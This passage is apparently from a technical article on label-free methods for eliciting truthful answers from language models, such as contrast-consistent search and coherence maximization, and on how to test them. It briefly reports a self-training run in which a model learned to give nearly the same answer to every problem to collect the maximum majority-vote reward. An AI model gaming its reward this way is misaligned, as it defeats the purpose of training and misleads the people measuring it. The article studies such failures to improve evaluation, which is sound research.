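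$$\text{relative confidence}=\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

where $G$ and $P$ are the scores for the mathematics and the political opinions, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. The result is 1 if every opinion gets the average mathematics score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well, scoring above 0.8 on the same scale as before. If the two averages are equal, a value below 0.6 means that the opinion scores were more than 80% as spread out as the mathematics scores, so the method separates opinions nearly as sharply as mathematics solutions. Contrast-consistent search failed differently. It separated the examples by data set, which would be less likely with a more natural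 mixture of questions.

Joint inference fails when the model has none of the relevant information. Wen and colleagues designed such a task by imagining someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word, and asked which was better. Internal Coherence Maximization did no better than random guessing with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The correct labels followed a simple rule, but nothing in the task connected that rule with the quality of a poem.

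### Remedies for shared errors

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a method to keep contrast-consistent search from picking up salient features. It groups similar pairs of activations and subtracts each group's averages, so that differences between the groups matter less. In the February 2026 tests, the method did not noticeably improve accuracy when a professor's opinion was present.

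The same researchers hoped that if the most salient feature was wrong, a less salient one might be right. They combined 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or the leading directions from PCA. Each new probe got a weight of 1 if it agreed with the existing group on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. On the political statements, only the PCA ensemble produced labels that matched factual accuracy better than political leaning. No ensemble did well on all the tests. Because this method weights probes by their agreement with the group, it can't remove an error that most of them share.

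**Using labels from easier tasks.** The probe trained on number comparisons did best on the unbalanced command data with the larger model because the balance of that data could not affect it. Known answers to easy questions also show which group of labels is true. The researchers tried adding such answers to contrast-consistent search and using them to weight the probes in an ensemble. Both methods sometimes helped, but neither did so reliably. Easy questions can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because people's beliefs about those questions are correct.

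**Modelling the correlations between judges.** If several models answer the same questions, their votes need not count equally. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that the best weight for a model with accuracy $x_i$ on questions with $K$ possible answers is

$$w_i=\ln\frac{(K-1)\,x_i}{1-x_i}$$

provided that the models' answers are independent once the true answer is fixed. With two possible answers, this is the log-odds, the same weight that a MaxSAT solver needs. A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, so it takes six models with 60% accuracy to outvote it.

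Calculating these weights seems to require known answers, but under the same assumption, the rate at which models agree reveals their accuracy. For two possible answers, let $a_{ij}$ be how often models $i$ and $j$ agree. Then

$$2a_{ij}-1=(2x_i-1)(2x_j-1)$$

If three models have the same accuracy $x$ and any two of them agree 68% of the time, then $(2x-1)^2=0.36$, so each model is right either 80% or 20% of the time. The reversed solution appears here too, and Ai and colleagues rule it out by assuming that every model does at least as well as guessing.

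The estimate fails if the models share mistakes. Three models that are right only 60% of the time could also agree 68% of the time, if each pair is wrong together on 24% of the questions instead of the 16% that independence implies. The calculation would then put their accuracy at 80%, because agreement rates alone don't show whether the models agree on right answers or wrong ones.

Ai and colleagues extend their theory to cases where the models are not fully independent, and report that their methods consistently beat majority voting in tests on general knowledge questions, preferences between replies and data from a maternal health programme. Their results are more encouraging than those of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, but the two studies used different models, questions and voting rules. Weights based on agreement are worth trying when several differently trained models are available,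 but checking for shared errors still requires a sample of questions with known answers.

The most general reply is that truth is likely to be salient to a good pretrained model because it helps the model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text has just called the moon landing a hoax, the next sentence is more likely to claim that the Earth is flat. A model can therefore predict a text better if it keeps track of whether the text is reliable.

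They tested this with a tiny model trained on sequences that contained two facts, such as Churchill's nationality and the capital of France. Both facts were correct in a share $\rho$ of the sequences, and random in the rest. When there are many possible answers, inferring which kind of sequence it is saves up to

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits in predicting the second fact. That is 1 bit if half the sequences are correct and 0.08 bits if 99% are. The model first memorised the facts, and then, more slowly, developed activations that separated true sequences from false ones. It did so even when 99% of the sequences were correct.

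The evidence from real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, 2.1% of the events that annotators felt certain about were labelled "false", and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly denied a rumour, the rumoured event would be labelled "false", so the figures don't directly show that inaccurate statements cluster together.

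The argument also applies to features other than truth. Political leaning tends to stay the same throughout a text, so tracking it would similarly help a model predict the text, which fits the results on the PolitiFact statements. In the experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often with a given subject in the training data, so a common enough mistake would count as true.

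Denisov-Blanch and colleagues list reference sources, tools, human feedback and models trained on separate data as outside information that can break the pattern of shared errors. They also suggest using a model's predictions of other models' answers as a warning. If a model predicts broad agreement on a question where misconceptions are common, the system can look up the answer or leave the question for a person.

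## Testing whether the joint answers are more truthful

A test of joint inference needs some questions with known answers. The tester hides the known answers from the method, collects the model's separate and joint answers to the same questions, and checks which set is correct more often. The tester should use other questions to tune any settings, such as the balance between local scores and constraints.

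### Measure consistency and accuracy separately

A solver with hard constraints satisfies all of them by design, so 100% consistency shows only that the solver works. Withholding some constraints from the solver and measuring how often the joint answers satisfy them is more informative. Accuracy still has to be measured separately, against the labels.

Some published measures mix consistency with accuracy. For their questions about pictures, Mitchell and colleagues report "perfect consistency", which counts a group of related answers as consistent only if all of them are correct. Wrong answers that agree with each other therefore count as inconsistent. The measure rose from 36.0% to 40.9% for one model, but part of that rise reflects the gain in accuracy.

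Consistency and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) to predict the most common answers to survey questions in 13 countries. They then reran the search for the three countries with the lowest accuracy, holding a few answers fixed at the real survey results. For Nigeria, fixing four answers raised accuracy on new questions by more than 30 percentage points, to 70%, while the coherence score fell. The fixed answers had forced the search away from answers that were consistent with each other but wrong.

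### Count the answers that changed

Joint inference can affect accuracy only through the answers it changes. On true-or-false questions, every change either corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. Let $f$ be the share of answers that changed and $c$ the share of those changes that were corrections. Accuracy rises by $fc$ and falls by $f(1-c)$, so

$$\text{change in accuracy}=fc-f(1-c)=f(2c-1)$$

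Suppose a method changes 120 of 1,000 answers, 75 from wrong to right and 45 from right to wrong. Then $f$ is 0.12 and $c$ is 0.625, so the gain is 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample from a larger set, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 5 points. Treating the two accuracy figures as coming from different questions would give a much wider interval, because it ignores that 880 answers stayed the same.

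Accuracy improves only if more than half of the changes are corrections, which is hard to achieve when most of the original answers are already right. If 80% of them were right, changing 120 at random would correct about 24 and spoil about 96, a loss of 7 points. A method with $c$ at 0.625 is therefore much better than chance at finding errors, even though more than a third of its changes spoil right answers.

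Mitchell and colleagues counted both kinds of change in three experiments.

| Questions | Better | Worse | Share of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank statements | 723 | 277 | 72% |
| Questions about pictures | 576 | 238 | 71% |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 168 | 69 | 71% |

On the 6,751 questions about pictures, the net gain was (576 − 238) / 6,751, or 5.0 points, which matches the accuracy gain reported earlier. On BeliefBank, the net gain of 446 answers was only about 3.5% of the statements, but F1 rose by 0.076. F1 rose by more because it ignores correctly rejected statements, and most BeliefBank statements are false.

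When a question has more than two possible answers, a change can also replace one wrong answer with another. The formula still works if $f$ and $c$ exclude those changes, but their number is worth reporting.

Accuracy can stay almost the same even when a model changes many of its answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-3.5 to review and revise its own answers to grade-school mathematics problems. After two rounds, it had changed about a quarter of its answers, but accuracy had fallen only from 75.9% to 74.7%.

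### Check a random sample when labels are scarce

If the whole set isn't labeled, people can look up the right answers for a random sample of the changed answers. Suppose a method changes 1,200 of 10,000 true-or-false answers, and checkers find that 62 of 100 sampled changes were corrections. The 95% confidence interval for $c$ is then roughly 52% to 72%. With $f$ at 0.12, the estimated gain is 2.9 points, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 5.3.

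Checking 100 changed answers gives a much more precise estimate of the gain than checking 100 answers drawn from the whole set. Only about 12 answers in a sample from the whole set would have changed, and the estimate would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way instead of a little over 2. The sample has to be larger when corrections only slightly outnumber mistakes. Estimating $c$ to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 checks.

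The checkers should see the old and new answers in random order, without knowing which is which. The sample should also cover many separate parts of the constraint graph, because one wrong premise can change 20 answers at once, and checking all 20 reveals little more than checking one.

The checkers also make mistakes. If they are right with probability $r$ and their errors are random, the share of changes that they count as corrections, $c'$, satisfies

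$$2c'-1=(2c-1)(2r-1)$$

With checkers who are right 60% of the time, like the people who judged the blog posts, a true $c$ of 0.625 would look like 0.525, and distinguishing that from no gain would take well over a thousand checks. If the checkers share a misconception with the model, their errors aren't random, and they may count harmful changes as corrections.

This is a serious problem for the tasks that motivate label-free methods, since nobody can check the answers reliably. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* warns that a method could fail on such tasks without anyone noticing. The best available substitute for checking the answers is to test the method on tasks that have known answers and share the difficulties of the real task, such as the stress tests in the previous section.

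### Compare with repeated sampling

Joint methods usually run the model more often than plain questioning does, so some of their gain may come from the extra computing. A fair comparison uses the same amount of computing to ask the original questions repeatedly and take a vote among the answers. If the joint method asks four related questions for each original one, voting should use five answers per original question. Any runs of an entailment model should also be counted. If the user needed answers to all the related questions anyway, asking them doesn't count as extra computing.

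Huang and colleagues showed how much the number of answers matters when testing "debate", in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. Earlier researchers had compared three debating copies with a vote over three answers, even though each round of debate adds three more. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, where a single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

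| Answers per problem | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate looks slightly better than a vote over three answers but is five points worse than a vote over nine. Similarly, in the forecasting experiments described earlier, most of the apparent benefit of asking related questions disappeared when the baseline was ten runs of the same question.

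The simpler method should also get the same instructions as the joint method. Earlier researchers reported that self-correction raised the score on a constrained writing task from 44.0 to 67.0, but their request for feedback explained the task more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller explanation in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without self-correction, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1. If a joint method relies on the rule that only one of several candidate answers can be right, the prompt for the simpler method should state that rule too.

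### Shuffle the constraints

This check and the next one are proposed controls, not established tests, although some published experiments come close to them.

The tester keeps the shape of the constraint graph but shuffles the statements among its nodes, and each statement keeps its local score. A constraint that linked "a poodle is a dog" to "a poodle has a tail" might now link "a pine is a tree" to "a swallow has gills". Because the shape is unchanged, any set of constraints that could be satisfied before still can be. The tester solves perhaps 20 shuffled versions and compares their average gain with the gain on the original problem.

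If the gain comes from the information in the constraints, shuffling them should remove it. Some of the gain may remain, though, because any rule that forbids two statements from both being true turns some "yes" answers into "no". Even shuffled rules of this kind could therefore improve accuracy for a model like Macaw, which answers "yes" too often. If the real constraints gain 3 points and the shuffled ones gain 1, only about 2 points come from the constraints' content. A simple correction for the model's bias towards "yes" might provide the rest.

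The closest published control shuffles labels instead of constraints. Mahbub and colleagues took the labels from ICM and randomly changed some until the set was less coherent but its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the original. They then gave each set to a chat model as examples for predicting survey answers. The model was about eight points more accurate with the coherent labels on both sets of survey questions. On the international questions, it did no better with the altered labels than with no examples.

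That result, like a similar one from Wen and colleagues, shows that coherent labels can be better examples than equally accurate incoherent ones. It doesn't show that making labels coherent makes them more accurate, since the experiment held accuracy fixed. The shuffled constraints would directly test whether it does.

### Plant a false answer

The other proposed control measures how easily one confident mistake spreads. The tester picks a false statement that the model correctly rejects, sets its local score to 0.99 in favour of "true", reruns the joint inference, and counts how many other answers change from right to wrong. Repeating this for many statements gives an average and a worst case, and shows which statements cause the most errors. This is the practical counterpart of the single-error damage that Gui and Shen calculate.

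Trying several scores helps because the damage can start suddenly, as it did in the bat example. If the damage starts at scores the model often gives to wrong answers, the weights need a cap or the scores need better calibration.

Mitchell and colleagues did the reverse and planted true statements. For each question from Natural Questions, they took a sentence from the document that contained the answer and fixed it as true. For a question about Australia's first capital, the sentence stated that Melbourne was the initial capital, and the system changed its answer from Canberra to Melbourne. But 69 of the 237 changes in the table above (29%) made the answer worse. Even a true and relevant statement can make answers worse if the entailment model misjudges which answers the statement supports, so testers should also plant some true statements for comparison.

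Other researchers have planted errors in a single line of reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that inserted mistakes reduced success rates by an average of 78.1% for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 41.7% for larger ones, excluding DeepSeek-R1, which recovered much better. These experiments test whether a model corrects a mistake as it continues writing, while the proposed control tests whether the other answers in a constraint graph can outweigh a wrong one.

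### When the constraints give away the labels

All these checks can give misleadingly good results if whoever wrote the constraints used the true labels. This happened with TruthfulQA, where the model labels several proposed answers to each question as true or false. Wen and colleagues state the constraint as "two different answers cannot both be true", but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the constraints in the experiments came from the true labels. They required two answers to a question to get the same label if their true labels matched and opposite labels if they differed.

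Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government. Four of the proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the benchmark gives all four the same label. The constraints therefore require the four answers to be all true or all false. A model that knows London is a capital can get the other three right without knowing anything about them.

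The paper's rule would reveal much less. It allows five sets of labels for these four answers, one with no true answer and four with a single true one. After learning that London is wrong, we still wouldn't know which of the other three answers is true, or whether any of them is.

There is a second, less direct leak. If all four answers are labelled "true", they obviously contradict each other, and the model may assign a low probability to such a set of examples. ICM's score then favours labelling all four "false", which is correct, but this choice arises only because the constraints put the four answers together.

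The leak can be large. For example, a question with seven proposed answers, three true and four false, has 128 possible labelings, and the leaked constraints leave only two, the correct one and its exact reverse. If the model judges each answer correctly 70% of the time, independently and with equal confidence, choosing the one that agrees with more of its judgments gives the correct labels 87% of the time.

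Some TruthfulQA questions have several correct answers, which is a problem for the rule as Wen and colleagues state it. One of their examples asks for cities that get less rainfall than Boston, where applying the rule strictly would mean labelling correct answers false.

Wen and colleagues copied the data to a new file without the labels, but this would not reveal this leak if the new file still showed which answers belonged together. Still, the leak can't explain most of their result, because ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without any constraints.

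BeliefBank has a milder form of the problem, because many of its test labels were derived from its own rules. If a rule is wrong about some animal, a solver that applies it is marked correct for repeating the mistake. The entailment model that Mitchell and colleagues used mostly avoids this. But their training data for the program that turns each question and answer into a statement included half of the test facts. This probably matters little, because the program learns how to word statements, not which ones are true.

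Shuffling the constraints won't reveal whether they leak information from the labels, because it removes the gain either way. The safest precaution is to have someone without access to the labels write the constraints or run the program that produces them. The tester can also check whether a person who didn't know the answers could have written each constraint.

### Runs that improve and then collapse

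Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, before the program had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar trouble.

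Stopping the Alpaca run at its peak would have given a good result, but identifying the peak required the true labels. Reporting the peak as the accuracy of a label-free method would therefore be unfair, especially since the peak was brief.

Huang and colleagues found a more extreme case of using labels to decide when to stop. Earlier studies had let a model keep revising its answer until it matched the correct one. Revision could not lower accuracy under this rule, because correct answers were never revised. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy instead fell to 38.1% after one round.

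Accuracy can also rise and then collapse when a model trains on its own answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the majority. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems, accuracy on separate tests rose for the first 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same time, the model's answers to each problem suddenly agreed much more often, because it had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which earns the highest possible reward.

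A small number of labels was enough to prevent this. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the problems, about 174, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. That stopping point was close to the best one for every other test set. This is a sensible precaution for someone who can get that many labels, but the method is then no longer label-free, and any comparison should give competing methods the same labels.

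Other groups have used ICM successfully. Alizadeh and colleagues report that its labels were at least 81% accurate on a collection of everyday moral judgments for all four of their models. Mahbub and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points, each run taking four to six hours, and kept the labels with the highest score. Choosing by score requires no true labels, but it helps only if collapsed runs score lower than good ones.

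The highest-scoring labels are not always the most accurate. Mahbub and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which survey questions to ask people about. For Indonesia, the final labels with the highest coherence score were 75% accurate, while those with the lowest were 81% accurate. This was a single comparison with one random seed, so it doesn't show how often higher-scoring labels are less accurate.

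Anyone testing such a search should decide in advance when it will stop and how to choose between runs, then report the accuracy of every run at the stopping point. If the results vary as much as they did on Alpaca, an average over only the successful runs will overstate the accuracy a user without labels can expect.
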